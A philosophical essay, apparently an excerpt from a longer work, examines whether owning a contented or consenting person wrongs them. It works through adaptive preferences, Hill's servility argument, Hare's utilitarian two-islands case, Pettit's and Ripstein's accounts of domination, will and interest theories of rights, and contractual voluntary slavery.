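Berlin was thinking partly of the Stoics, ancient philosophers who taught people to want only what was in their power. One of them, Epictetus, had been a slave and claimed to be freer than his master. Berlin accepted that such discipline can bring serenity, but he compared it to treating a leg wound by cutting off the leg. His point also counts against Fitzhugh's claim that freedom from care is liberty. Berlin's account of what freedom is shows that Marta is unfree however content she feels, but it does not explain why being unfree is bad for her.

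In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster asked where such contentment comes from. The title refers to the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster observed that a utilitarian, who judges actions by how far they satisfy people's wants or make them happy, would find no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Anyone who uses his opinion to justify keeping him away is treating an effect of the exclusion as a reason for it, which is much the same complaint Rousseau had made about Aristotle.

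Elster objected to adaptive preferences, which come to fit a person's circumstances without the person noticing, but not to the deliberate self-discipline of someone like Epictetus or to preferences people learn through experience. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country will probably go on preferring it whichever is available. But a preference that arose only because the alternative was unavailable is likely to change once the alternative becomes available. This suggests testing a contented slave's preference by giving her a real opportunity to leave and seeing whether she still wants to stay.

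The test is more informative if she leaves than if she stays. If she soon wants to leave, her earlier contentment was weak evidence that slavery suited her. If she stays, her upbringing may have shaped her too deeply for a new option to change what she wants, or she may simply like her life. An owner also cannot carry out the test and remain her owner, since a slave who may leave whenever she likes is no longer under his control.

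Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, used cases of poverty to argue that people's satisfaction can be a bad measure of how they are doing. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) he wrote that people such as beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they could not otherwise carry on. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he described a survey done in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty of the widows did. Sen thought the widows were very unlikely to be healthier, since they were among the most deprived people in the region.

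Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed Sen's approach, gave a similar example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described badly malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had not thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme encouraged them to compare their conditions with others'. Nussbaum proposed that governments should secure a list of central capabilities, or things people are able to do and be, whether or not people currently ask for them. The list includes bodily health and the ability to plan one's own life. She did not think people should have to use these capabilities, so a person with enough to eat could still choose to fast.

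These examples support the desire-independence claim only up to a point. A doctor can examine a woman who says she is well and find that she is malnourished. No comparable examination could show that Marta is mistaken when she says she doesn't care about running her own life. Sen and Nussbaum give good evidence that contentment can hide a deprivation, but the evidence on health doesn't settle whether lacking an unwanted liberty is a deprivation, because that is a question about values.

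Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warned against using the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss what oppressed people say they want. She pointed out that outsiders often mistake a compromise for indifference. A woman who stays with a violent husband may care a great deal about her safety, but she could lose her home and children if she left. Khader also denied that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy, since someone may undervalue her own health while making sensible judgements about everything else. She called a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person might well give it up after reflection and under better conditions. Because outsiders can easily misjudge this, she wanted them to talk to the person before deciding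 that her preference was inappropriately adaptive.

Cartwright, who treated a slave's wish to run away as a disease, shows why her warning matters. An abolitionist who treats every slave's wish to stay as a symptom of slavery makes a similar mistake, because he too lets nothing the slave says count against his theory. As Douglass's stories show, a slave who says she is content may also be protecting herself, so listening to her properly means making it safe for her to give another answer. Her owner need not keep his powers in the meantime, because he can give them up and let her go on living and working in his house if she wants to.

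### The deferential wife

The arguments so far have been about whether Marta has lost something. The moral philosopher Thomas Hill gave a reason to think she might have a complaint even if she has lost nothing according to any theory of well-being. In "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), he describes a woman he calls the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see, and willingly moves to a new city for his career. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and she believes a woman's proper role is to serve her family, though she does not think women are less able than men.

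Hill thought that there was something wrong here which her happiness did not remove. In his view, the fault was not in the cooking or in any other particular service, because someone might do all of the same things out of love, or as part of a fair exchange, without being servile. Servility is an attitude, and a person who defers only to avoid a beating does not have it. The Deferential Wife has it because she doesn't understand, or doesn't properly value, her position as a moral equal. Hill's argument, which he drew from Kant, runs roughly as follows:

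1. Morality gives every person certain rights as the equal of everyone else.
2. Everyone ought to respect morality.
3. Respecting morality includes respecting the rights it gives to people, and a person's own rights are among them.
4. So someone who treats her own rights as unimportant fails to respect morality, even if she is happy and harms nobody else.

This argument is about what the wife owes herself, and Hill says much less about what her husband does to her. But it assumes that she keeps her rights even while she disregards them, which means her husband must still respect them. Suppose an old woman leaves her house to a niece who thinks she doesn't deserve it and never asks for it. The executor still may not move in. The niece's low opinion of her own claim explains why she doesn't complain, but it doesn't make the house his. Likewise, if Marta has a right not to be a slave, she keeps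 it even if she thinks it is worthless, particularly if her owner taught her to think so.

A defender of premise 1 can object that Hill assumes Marta has the right. He thinks people have rights because there are things they want, so he will say that Marta doesn't have this one. Tooley's desire-based theory protects her only by making an exception for indoctrination. Hill's example doesn't refute premise 1, but it makes the premise harder to accept, because anyone who holds it must say that a person can lose her equal standing by coming to believe that she doesn't have it. That would give people in power a strong motive to teach the belief.

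Sneddon suggests a way to support the right without appealing to desires. He expects that most people, if asked what is wrong with slavery, would say it is unjust. He starts from Aristotle's principle that we should treat equals equally, which means that we need a relevant difference between two people to justify treating them differently. Marta can reflect and make plans just as her owner can, so he needs to name a difference that justifies owning her. The obvious one is that she is content. But if contentment were enough, he would have to agree that someone could rightly have enslaved him, provided they had raised him to enjoy it. Few owners would accept that, though one who did would be consistent.

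### Hare's two islands

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher and utilitarian, defended almost the opposite view in "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979). Hare had worked on the Burma railway as a prisoner of war of the Japanese, and he remarked that he had, in a manner of speaking, been a slave himself. He wanted to answer the common criticism that utilitarianism would approve of slavery if slavery produced the most happiness. He accepted that utilitarianism would approve of it in some imaginable circumstances, which he described.

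In Hare's story, the European powers withdraw from the Caribbean early in the nineteenth century and leave two neighbouring islands, Juba and Camaica, to govern themselves. In Juba, a capable former slave takes power and keeps slavery, but he bans cruel punishments, improves working conditions and pays the slaves a wage. They are still slaves, because the state tells them where to live and work. In Camaica, the slaves free themselves and divide up the land, but the economy collapses and many people starve. So many Camaicans set out for Juba in fishing boats, hoping to become slaves there, that the Jubans have to employ coastguards to keep them out.

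Hare thought it would be wrong to abolish slavery in Juba if the facts were like this. According to *Slaves and Citizens* (1985), he held that slavery is wrong because in practice it would generally increase misery, not because it violates fundamental human rights. He also doubted that real masters would stay humane, and expected their consciences to decay under such a system until any advantages had disappeared.

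Unlike Marta, the Jubans may well want freedom, and prefer slavery only because the free people they can see are starving. *Slaves and Citizens* notes that Camaica's troubles come from inefficient government, so the story compares a well-run slave society with a badly run free one. A prosperous island without slaves would presumably be better than either. In *Slavery and Utilitarianism*, an online discussion started by natcphd (2013), one contributor argues that if a slave's work is worth doing, someone will pay a free person to do it. Hare avoids this problem by stipulating that Juba's government needs slavery to control the economy, but it is hard to think of a real country where that was true.

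This dependence on the facts is deliberate. In a passage that natcphd quotes, Hare says that utilitarianism is "exposed to the facts", so a utilitarian has to show from history that slavery produces misery. To see how such an argument works for people like Marta, suppose a law allows people to own anyone who seems content. If the owner has judged correctly, the slave scores 8 instead of 6 and gains 2. If he has misjudged her, or later becomes cruel, she scores 1 instead of 6 and loses 5. If *p* is the proportion of cases that turn out well, the average gain is 2*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent. Owners have an interest in seeing contentment and slaves have reasons to fake it, so the law would probably leave slaves worse off on average. But if some reliable check raised *p* to 95 per cent, the average gain would be 1.65, and Hare's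 objection would no longer apply unless the law had bad effects on other people.

Most readers feel that slavery in Juba would still be wrong. Hare replied that this feeling is not good evidence. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people rely on simple principles and the feelings that go with them, because they rarely have the time or impartiality to work out the effects of each action. At the critical level, they ask which principles it would be best for people to have. A strong horror of slavery is very good to have in the actual world, where slavery has nearly always been cruel and people who profit from it are good at finding excuses. But because this feeling suits the cases people are likely to meet, we should expect it to persist when we imagine a case where the usual reasons against slavery are missing. Hare could therefore explain why we condemn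 slavery in Juba without agreeing that we are right to condemn it.

This is a serious problem for Cochrane, whose argument depends on what most of us think about Truman and the woman who grew up to serve. It is hard to imagine a slave who really is content for life without also remembering what slaveholders usually do. But Hare's reply has limits. Contented slaves and deferential wives are less far-fetched than Juba, since people much like them have existed. Explaining where a feeling came from also does not show that it is mistaken. People learned to value honesty in a world where lies usually do damage, but a man may still be right to mind that his friends lied to him harmlessly for years. Hare also had to start from a judgement about what matters, and a critic can ask why his judgement that only people's preferences count should be more reliable than the judgement that nobody should own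 Marta.

Natcphd finds three arguments against slavery in Hare's article. The first is that slavery causes misery. The second is that it is inconsistent, because it gives unequal weight to the equal interests of slaves and free people. The third, as natcphd describes it with some mockery, is that slavery is wrong because Hare said so. The argument from inconsistency works well for a slave who wants to be free as much as her master does, but it is little help in Marta's case. Giving her preferences equal weight means giving full weight to her preference for staying where she is, and she has no wish for freedom to weigh against it.

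If Marta's contentment is real and would last, Hare must therefore say that her owner does not wrong her by keeping her. He can still say that the owner acts wrongly, because keeping even one happy slave helps to preserve an institution that makes other people miserable, and that nobody should trust an owner's word about how happy his slaves are. But these objections are on behalf of other slaves, including those whose owners have misjudged their happiness. Kant similarly objected to cruelty to animals because it makes people more likely to mistreat each other, not because it wrongs the animals.

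A later contributor to natcphd's discussion asked whether slavery would be acceptable if drugs, surgery or genetic engineering made the slaves happy. Hare has a good answer for an adult who wants to be free. She also wants people to leave her brain alone, and operating on her would override that wish. This answer does not work for someone whose owner shaped her wants from infancy, before she had any view about her freedom. Hare could object to any harm that such an upbringing did to her or to other people, but if it did none, he would have no objection left to make on her behalf.

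## Does the wrong lie in the master's power?

Hare thought slavery was wrong because it frustrates what people want. Other philosophers think the owner wrongs the slave simply by having her in his power, whether or not he uses that power and whether or not she minds. If they are right, premise 1 of the no-loss defence is false.

### The kindly master

Suppose Marta's owner never gives her an order. She decides what to cook, keeps some money of her own and visits friends when she likes. From day to day she has about as many choices as a paid housekeeper. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who has revived an ancient Roman idea of freedom, would still call her unfree. In an interview with Persuasion, he explains that the Romans thought having a master made someone unfree, and that they illustrated this with a slave whose master is kindly and gentle. This idea of freedom is called republican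 liberty, after the Roman Republic.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one person interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. He dominates the choice if he can interfere more or less at will. If an employer could sack a clerk for talking about politics but lets him talk, the employer still dominates that choice, because the clerk speaks only with permission. For Pettit, such a power is clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as moving house or managing one's own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye and such powers give them no good reason for fear or deference. Marta lacks that protection even if she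 feels no fear, since her owner could take away all her liberties tomorrow.

Marta would be unfree even if she didn't know that she was a slave. Suppose a woman works for years as a housekeeper, believing she is free, and then finds a valid deed of ownership over her in her employer's desk. If he knew about the deed, then on Pettit's account he dominated her all along. The historian Josiah Ober, who also thinks that a kind master's servants are unfree, adds that they must stay watchful and restrain themselves in case he changes his mind. That is probably true of most slaves, but Marta trusts her owner and does neither. Pettit's account still applies to her because it concerns what her owner can do, not how she responds.

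Pettit thinks a power that nobody uses matters partly, but not only, because somebody might use it. Suppose Marta's owner has a one in a thousand chance of turning cruel this year, and a free woman in the next town has the same chance of being kidnapped by a gang that has not yet formed. The two women run the same risk, but Marta's owner already has power over her, while nobody yet has such power over the other woman. Pettit holds that this gives Marta a further complaint, which remains however small the risk becomes.

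Someone who counts only harms will say that the two women are equally well placed. Pettit's example of the clerk won't change his mind, because he can agree that the clerk speaks by permission and still ask why that is bad if the employer always gives permission. Pettit's best answer is that needing permission puts one adult below another. Marta can go to market because her owner allows it, while he needs nobody's permission. That is a reason to object on behalf of anyone who could otherwise have been the owner's equal, even someone who doesn't care about being equal.

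### Using another person's powers

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein reaches a similar conclusion from Kant. In "Beyond the Harm Principle" (2006), he imagines napping in somebody's bed while she is out, a case much like the stranger on the sofa. He thinks this would wrong her, although it would do no damage, because he would be using what is hers for a purpose she did not choose.

Ripstein argues that everyone has a right to independence, which means deciding for oneself what to use one's powers for. The philosopher Angie Pepper quotes him in Justice Everywhere's *Is it Wrong to Make Animals Work for Us?*: "You remain independent if no one else gets to tell you what to do." An independent person may decide badly or have few options. A shopkeeper who loses most of his customers to a cheaper shop next door is poorer but just as independent, because nobody has taken over his powers. Marta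 is comfortable but has no independence, because somebody else has the final say over what her time and her hands are for.

Pettit looks at what the kindly master can do without anyone stopping him, while Ripstein looks at who has the say over what the slave does. Their accounts can disagree if a man inherits a slave and never hears about it. Pettit's account implies that he doesn't dominate her, because it requires a dominator to know about his power. Ripstein could still object that the law gives this man the say over what she does.

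Laura Valentini argues in *Kant, Ripstein and the circle of freedom* that Ripstein's idea of freedom is circular, because he means it to explain all our rights but has to assume some of them first. For example, a thief who empties the shopkeeper's till interferes with his independence and a rival who attracts his customers does not, but we can only tell the two apart if we already know that the money is his and the customers are not. Similarly, Ripstein can say that an owner usurps Marta's powers only if they belong to her. Most people will grant that they do, since it is hard to see who else they could belong to. But a defender of slavery who denies that an infant has any claim over itself rejects the assumption that Ripstein's argument depends on.

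### Beings that cannot understand the relation

Neither account requires the slave to understand her situation. In this respect, Pettit's theory covers more cases than that of his critic Niko Kolodny, who thinks the real evil is inferiority. As Pettit describes Kolodny's view, one person subordinates another only if the weaker one registers the difference in power, for instance by feeling fear or gratitude. Marta may well be grateful, so she may count as subordinated. But a newborn baby doesn't register the difference, so an owner might dominate her but would not subordinate her.

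But both accounts require other abilities that a baby lacks. For Pettit, a choice consists of options that a person can take or leave as she wishes. A two-year-old who wants the red cup and not the blue one has a choice that someone could dominate, whereas a newborn hardly has any. Neither can exercise basic liberties like making contracts, whether enslaved or not. In *Republican Children*, Brooks (2024) notes that Pettit admits his conception of the citizenry leaves children out. Pettit thinks citizens are free under a law if they control it by reasoning together about it, which requires the ability to reason and take part in discussion.

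Pepper points out that Ripstein's account has the same problem. It grants independence only to beings that can reflect on and revise their purposes, so it leaves out animals and many human beings. Pepper would extend independence to any creature that feels and has a will of its own. Kant himself included children, writing in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that parents may not treat a child as their property, because they have brought a free being into the world without its consent. This argument works if we may count a baby as free because of the adult she will become, but it gives less support for protecting a woman with a severe cognitive disability who will never be able to reflect on her purposes.

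Ripstein says that a person is entitled to set her own purposes, and also that nobody may require her to be an instrument for someone else's. The second part might still protect a being that cannot set purposes. For example, a man who pledged a baby as security for a loan would be using her for his purposes, although she has none for him to override. But Ripstein objects to using people as instruments because they can set purposes for themselves. Anyone who wants to protect the baby without relying on her future ability to set purposes needs another reason why she may not be used, such as her moral status.

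Parental power is a difficulty for the view that slavery is wrong because of the master's power. Parents decide what a baby eats, where she lives and which religion she grows up in, and she can do nothing about it. If having that much power over someone is enough to wrong her, nearly every parent wrongs their child, and domination doesn't distinguish slavery from parenthood.

### An owner bound by welfare laws

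Republicans reply that power over someone does not dominate her if something forces the holder to use it in her interests. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit called interference non-arbitrary to the extent that it has to track the interests and ideas of the person who suffers it. A baby has no ideas about her upbringing, so interference with her can track only her interests.

Brooks uses a related idea to defend parents. He argues that their authority is legitimate if it aims at the child's independence as an adult, becomes less intensive as she grows, and stays within limits that citizens can discuss and justify. Two families may then make different decisions about meat or religion without dominating their children. Gheaus (2021) argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that parenting as we know it does dominate children, because parents have so much power and the standards for getting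 and keeping it are so low. She thinks that removing all domination would sacrifice too much of what is valuable in child-rearing, so the aim should be to reduce it.

To see what the republican reply implies about slavery, imagine a country where people may own adults with severe cognitive disabilities, subject to strict welfare laws. One of these adults is Elsa, who will never understand what an owner is. Her owner must give her good food, medical care and company. Inspectors visit without warning, and a court will take Elsa away from him if he breaks these laws.

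Elsa's owner may still sell her. If a family three hundred miles away offers a good price and an equally comfortable room, he can accept, and Elsa will never again see the nurse she loves. The welfare laws set a minimum, but beyond that he can decide to suit himself, so he still has a good deal of dominating power over her. Parents who move to another city may also part their child from a nurse she loves, but they are supposed to take the child's feelings into account.

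The legislature could close this gap by requiring him to make every decision for Elsa's good. He could then sell her only if the move benefited her, and he could not borrow against her or lend her out for profit. Even if the law still called him her owner, he would have lost an owner's powers and become a trustee, someone who may use his authority only for the good of the person under it.

That result is attractive, but the legislature could instead forbid only those decisions that would make Elsa worse off. Her owner could then sell her at a profit whenever the new household would suit her equally well and she would lose nobody she cared about. Pettit allows that people may not need protection from interference that does them only trivial harm, and these sales would do Elsa none. A republican who looks only at her interests therefore probably cannot explain what is wrong with the sales,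 unless he adds that nobody should be in a position to profit from selling her. This addition is closer to Ripstein's objection to using people as instruments than to Pettit's objection to unchecked power.

Some republicans ask for more than a duty to serve someone's interests. In *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, Allen and von Essen discuss the requirement that people be able to challenge the status others assign to them, though they deny that lacking this ability makes domination unavoidable. If the ability is necessary for escaping domination, welfare laws could never be enough for Elsa, who cannot challenge anything. But then her trustee would also dominate her, and all parents would dominate their newborns. A republican therefore has to choose between a strict test, which even the best carers fail, and a test based on interests, which a sufficiently regulated owner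 might pass.

### Who can have a right not to be owned?

If an owner wrongs the baby he owns, and doesn't merely act wrongly, it is natural to say that he violates her right not to be owned. Whether she can have such a right depends on what rights are. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that having a right means having control over another person's duty, a view called the will theory of rights. Course notes from Pomona College describe his example of a man who promises a friend that he will look after the friend's mother. The mother benefits if the man keeps his promise, but the friend has the right, because the friend can insist on the promise or release him from it.

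Applied to a baby whom someone buys and keeps as a slave, the theory has the following consequence:

1. Someone has a right against another person only if she can control that person's duty, by insisting on it or waiving it.
2. A baby can neither insist on a duty nor waive it.
3. So a baby has no rights against anyone, and in particular no right against a buyer that he not own her.
4. Nobody can violate a right that doesn't exist.
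5. So the buyer does not violate the baby's rights by enslaving her.

The first step is the will theory itself, and the second is plainly true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, the theory also excludes people with severe mental disabilities and people in comas. It would exclude Elsa too. A slave child would have no right against her owner until she was old enough to claim it.

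The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick thought this was a good reason to reject the will theory. His 1976 essay, which Nino (1992) reprints in *Rights*, starts from the claim that every child has a right to care, nurture and, if possible, love. A baby cannot release her parents from their duty to care for her. Will theorists usually say that someone else can hold this power on her behalf, but her representatives are normally her parents, and it would be absurd if they could excuse themselves. A court can move a neglected child to another home, but MacCormick points out that this does not waive the parents' duty, since they may still be punished for the neglect. Officials are also not free to choose whether to enforce the duty, because if the child needs more care, somebody must provide it.

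The same argument is an even bigger problem for the will theory when applied to the right not to be owned. If a baby's guardian can waive that right for her, then a guardian who sells her has waived it, and the buyer violates no right of hers. If the guardian cannot waive it and has no choice about enforcing it, then nobody controls the buyer's duty in the way the theory requires, so the baby has no right for him to violate.

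MacCormick's alternative is a version of the interest theory, on which a right protects something good for the person who has it. For MacCormick, saying that all children have a right to some treatment presupposes that the treatment is normally good for each of them, and so important that it would be wrong to withhold it from any of them. Joseph Raz, in the same collection, says that someone has a right if an aspect of her well-being is a reason for holding another person to be under a duty. Neither definition requires the right-holder to claim or understand the right.

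MacCormick also explains why rights and choice so often go together. In a liberal society we presume that adults are the best judges of their own good, so we let them decide whether to insist on their rights. We don't presume this about small children, so we protect them without giving them that choice. He thinks Hart mistook the choice, which is a common feature of adults' rights, for what makes something a right.

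### How defenders of the will theory reply

Hart could accept that the buyer violates no right of the baby's and still say the buyer does something terrible. He thought we have duties not to mistreat babies and animals, and that saying they also have "a right" only adds confusion. A moral code made up only of prohibitions, like much of the Ten Commandments, could forbid owning babies without giving anyone rights.

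MacCormick replies that rights do add something, because they limit the kind of reason that can justify a duty. We might say that children ought to be well fed so that they don't become a burden on the taxpayer, but it would be odd to say that they have a right to food for that reason. He compares this to saying that turkeys have a right to be well fed so that they will be fat at Christmas. Similarly, if a law required owners to feed their slaves only to protect the value of the owners' property, it would give the slaves no right to food in MacCormick's sense.

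This reply shows that the reason for a duty matters, but a will theorist can agree. He can say that what ownership would do to a baby is the reason nobody may own her, without saying that she has a right not to be owned. MacCormick calls it moral blindness not to recognise that children have a right to care, but he does not accuse will theorists of it. He accepts that someone can see that morality demands such care and object only to calling it a right. The will theory removes one of the usual ways of explaining the wrong done to the baby, but it does not support the no-loss defence, which says that the owner does her no wrong.

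In a later essay on Bentham's theory of rights, Hart gave another reply, which keeps the right. He said that a child's legal powers belong to the child even while a representative exercises them. The representative may do only what the child could have done as a competent adult, and the child takes over the powers on coming of age without anyone having to transfer them. This fits a child who inherits a house well, but it is harder to apply to Elsa, who will never take over. It also makes the baby's position depend on whether a competent adult could waive the right not to be owned. If an adult could, Hart needs another rule to stop a guardian from waiving it for the baby.

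The interest theory avoids these problems, but it only allows for babies to have a right not to be owned. To prove that they have one, someone must show that not being owned is normally good for every baby and that this good is important enough to impose a duty on everybody else. This is fairly easy for most babies, because they will grow up to want to run their own lives, and a parent who cannot sell them is a safer guardian than an owner who can. Since MacCormick says "normally", an unusually kind owner would be an exception that does not cancel the right.

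Elsa's case is harder because she will never run her own life. Her interests in good care and in staying with people she loves clearly support a right to both. They also support a right not to be under the power of someone who can ignore those interests, which rules out ordinary ownership. But if the law reliably prevented her owner from making her life worse, it would be hard to see how a sale the law allowed would damage her well-being. Someone who thinks the sale would still violate her rights must either identify an interest the sale would harm or base the right on her moral status rather than her well-being.

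## Would consent justify enslavement if it were given?

In Hart's reply, the baby's protection depends on whether a competent adult could waive the right not to be owned. The non-consent objection, that the being never gave its permission, raises the same question. Borrowing your bicycle without asking is wrong only because you haven't given permission. But if an examiner raises a student's mark without asking her, it would still have been wrong with her permission. We need to know whether permission would make slavery acceptable, as it would the loan, or leave it wrong, like raising the mark.

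Suppose Peter, a healthy, well-informed adult under no pressure, asks a neighbour to own him for life, and the neighbour agrees. If the neighbour wrongs Peter by owning him, lack of consent cannot fully explain why slavery is wrong.

A critic could avoid this conclusion by saying that Peter's consent doesn't count, because nobody can validly agree to be a slave. The non-consent objection would then cover every slave, including Peter. But the critic would have to say why this agreement is void when so many others are binding, and that reason would be the deeper explanation of why enslavement is wrong.

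### Slavery by contract

Many writers have defended slavery as a bargain. David Ellerman (2024), in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, cites Justinian's code of Roman law, which lists three ways to become a slave: being born to a slave mother, being captured in war, and, for a free person over twenty, letting himself be sold to share in the price. Only the last is plainly a contract, but later writers argued that the other two also involved agreements. Thomas Hobbes argued that a defeated enemy who accepts his life in return for obedience has made a covenant, and that the master's right comes from this covenant rather than the victory.

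The German jurist Samuel von Pufendorf (1632–1694) treated even the enslavement of a slave's baby as a bargain. He said the master fed the child long before it could work, and a lifetime of service would not be worth much more than its keep, so the grown child could not leave without the master's permission. But a baby doesn't agree to any terms, and if feeding a child created such a debt, parents could claim their children's labour for life.

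In the decade before the American Civil War, at least six states passed laws that let free Black people become slaves voluntarily. Those states treated free Black people so harshly that a signature under such a law is poor evidence of a free choice. Ellerman's case does not rest on such doubts. In *Why was Slavery Wrong?*, he complains that people who condemn slavery simply as involuntary have forgotten the long tradition of defending it by appeal to consent. Someone who objects only that the consent was never real has no objection to Peter's case, where the consent is real.

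### Locke on powers nobody has

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke argued that nobody can enslave himself by agreement:

1. A slave's master has absolute power over him, including the power to kill him at will.
2. Nobody can give another person more power than he has himself.
3. Nobody has the power to take his own life.
4. So nobody can give a master the power to kill him, and nobody can make himself a slave.

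The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *John Locke* traces the third step to Locke's belief that God made human beings and owns them. Readers who don't believe this, or who think suicide is sometimes permissible, can reject the step.

Even if all the steps are true, the argument rules out less than it seems to. Locke says that people in ancient Israel did sell themselves, but "only to drudgery, not to slavery", because the master could not kill them and had to free a servant whose eye or tooth he had knocked out. The English jurist William Blackstone similarly argued in 1765 that a master could have a right to someone's service for life, which he compared to an apprentice's service for seven years. Peter's neighbour could therefore satisfy Locke by promising not to kill or maim Peter. But if the neighbour could still sell Peter, lend him out and leave him to an heir, Peter would be a slave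 under the 1926 Convention, which does not require an owner to have every power of ownership.

### Rousseau and the courier

In *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau rejected Hobbes's kind of bargain, in which a captive promises to obey the victor in exchange for his life. He argued that soldiers may kill enemies who are fighting, but not enemies who have surrendered. The victor therefore has no right to take the captive's life, and the captive owes him nothing for sparing it.

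Rousseau argued more generally that any contract of slavery is void because it is completely one-sided, giving one party absolute authority and requiring unlimited obedience from the other. If Peter's neighbour may demand everything from him, Peter can claim nothing in return, because everything Peter has, including any right, already belongs to the neighbour.

The philosopher Danny Frederick, who defends some voluntary slavery, answers on OUPblog with a counterexample. If you pay a courier in advance to deliver a parcel, you have no further duty to her under the contract, but she must still deliver it. Similarly, a buyer could pay Peter before the slavery begins, provided Peter spends the money by then, or could pay someone whom Peter names. The buyer would have no duties left when Peter became a slave, so it would not matter that Peter could no longer enforce them.

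The courier example shows that a contract can leave duties on one side only. But the reply covers only bargains in which the buyer can pay the whole price beforehand. Rousseau assumed that a man who sells himself does so at least for his subsistence, which a buyer can only provide over time. If Peter sells himself for food and shelter, he is owed them while he is a slave and cannot insist on them. Rousseau's objection still applies to that bargain, which is probably the one a starving person would want.

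### What a person cannot hand over

Rousseau also claimed that someone who gives up his liberty takes all morality out of his actions. Ellerman develops this into his main argument, that a person cannot transfer responsible agency, the ability to decide what to do and to answer for it. If an employer hires a man to help with a robbery, the law holds both responsible. The man may have agreed to be a mere tool, but he could not carry out that agreement, because he still had to choose to obey.

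Ellerman says that slave law could not consistently deny this fact. A judge in the American South wrote that slaves were persons when they committed crimes but "things, not persons" in civil matters. Ellerman also imagines a man who envies his rich neighbour's dogs and contracts to be one of them, with several walks a day and meat for dinner. If the neighbour tires of the arrangement and has the man put down, the neighbour has committed murder. The contract gave the man the legal position of a dog without making him one. Ellerman concludes that any contract with such a mismatch between legal position and fact is void, even if both parties sincerely wanted it.

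Frederick replies that Peter need not give up his agency. Peter gives his neighbour the *right* to direct his actions but keeps the *power* to direct them, so he can disobey and deserve blame for it. A slave also need not legally be a thing. Frederick (2014), in *Voluntary Slavery*, points out that every society with slaves has punished them for crimes, and says that being like property in some respects does not make a person property.

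I think this answers the claim that the contract is impossible. Ellerman can still say that it is wrong to put a responsible adult permanently under someone else's orders. He compares it with the old English law of marriage, which merged a wife's legal existence into her husband's. In his view, reformers abolished that contract because it treated competent women as incompetent, even if they had married willingly. Employees also take orders, and Ellerman accepts that his objection applies to them too. He regards employment as renting a person and has written a book in favour of abolishing it. For those who think an ordinary job is acceptable, the obvious difference from Peter's position is that an employee can resign.

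### Freedom to give up freedom

John Stuart Mill's objection in *On Liberty* (1859) is based on this inability to leave. Mill thought that other people should generally not interfere with a choice that affects only the person who makes it, partly because the choice is evidence that the person finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable. When Peter signs the contract, we have this evidence. Ten years later we don't, because he would still be there even if he hated it. Mill also argued that it is not freedom for a man "to be allowed to alienate his freedom," because selling himself gives up all future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

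The point about evidence is a good reason not to enforce the contract after Peter has changed his mind. It is a weaker reason for thinking the neighbour wrongs him if he never changes it. Mill's remark about alienating freedom is also hard to apply, because people often give up some freedom to get more. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Sneddon discusses, drew from Mill the principle that the state may restrict people for their own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for them. He thought this could also justify laws requiring seatbelts and motorcycle helmets. But suppose that at forty Peter sells himself into slavery starting at seventy, and uses the money to travel, study and do as he likes for thirty years. If all that matters is how much freedom he has over his lifetime, the sale might be a good idea.

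Sneddon thinks that Mill and Dworkin have picked the wrong value. He argues that selling oneself is unjust because of what the right to self-rule is based on. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's moral status depends on other facts about him, so it cannot change unless some of those facts change.
2. The right to rule one's own life depends on having the mental capacities for it, which in turn depend on the brain.
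3. Selling oneself leaves these capacities as they were.
4. So Peter still has the right after the sale, and the neighbour who treats him as having lost it acts unjustly.

This explains why Sneddon can accept some suicides while rejecting all self-sale. Death destroys the capacities the right depends on, but a slave still has them. It also explains why he sees something respectful in freeing a slave who is about to die. She will have no time to use her freedom, but her owner has acknowledged her authority over her own life.

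The second step needs more support than Sneddon gives it. When Peter sells his car, the sale ends his right to drive it without any change in his brain. A defender of voluntary slavery can say that signing the contract likewise ends his right to self-rule, because that right depends on both having the capacities and not having signed it away. Sneddon may be right that the capacities are enough by themselves, but he needs to show it, because someone who thinks that Peter can waive the right will not grant it.

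### The case for letting Peter do it

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. "I believe that it would," he answered. Frederick notes that he gave no argument for this, and Ellerman cites a report that Nozick later came to think some rights should be inalienable, meaning that a person cannot give them up even by consent. Stephen Kershnar does give an argument in *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003). He holds that a person can waive the right not to be enslaved, so a slavery contract violates no right, and that the law should allow it because of a general presumption in favour of free contract. He and the economist Walter Block also point out that slavery can be the lesser evil, for example when a parent sells himself to pay for his family's food or medicine. Such cases show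 why someone might consent, but they are also where we most doubt that he is free to refuse.

Frederick's own argument is that people who suspect they are "natural slaves" should be able to try slavery, even if they aren't desperate. He takes the term from Aristotle but uses it for anyone whose most fulfilling life would be as someone's slave, whatever their powers of reasoning. One of his examples is a weak-willed man who longs to serve well but knows he would give up if he could, much as an addict may ask a clinic to ignore his later pleas for drugs. Frederick claims only that such people might exist. He supports letting people try slavery because he thinks each person has to find out by trial and error what kind of life suits them.

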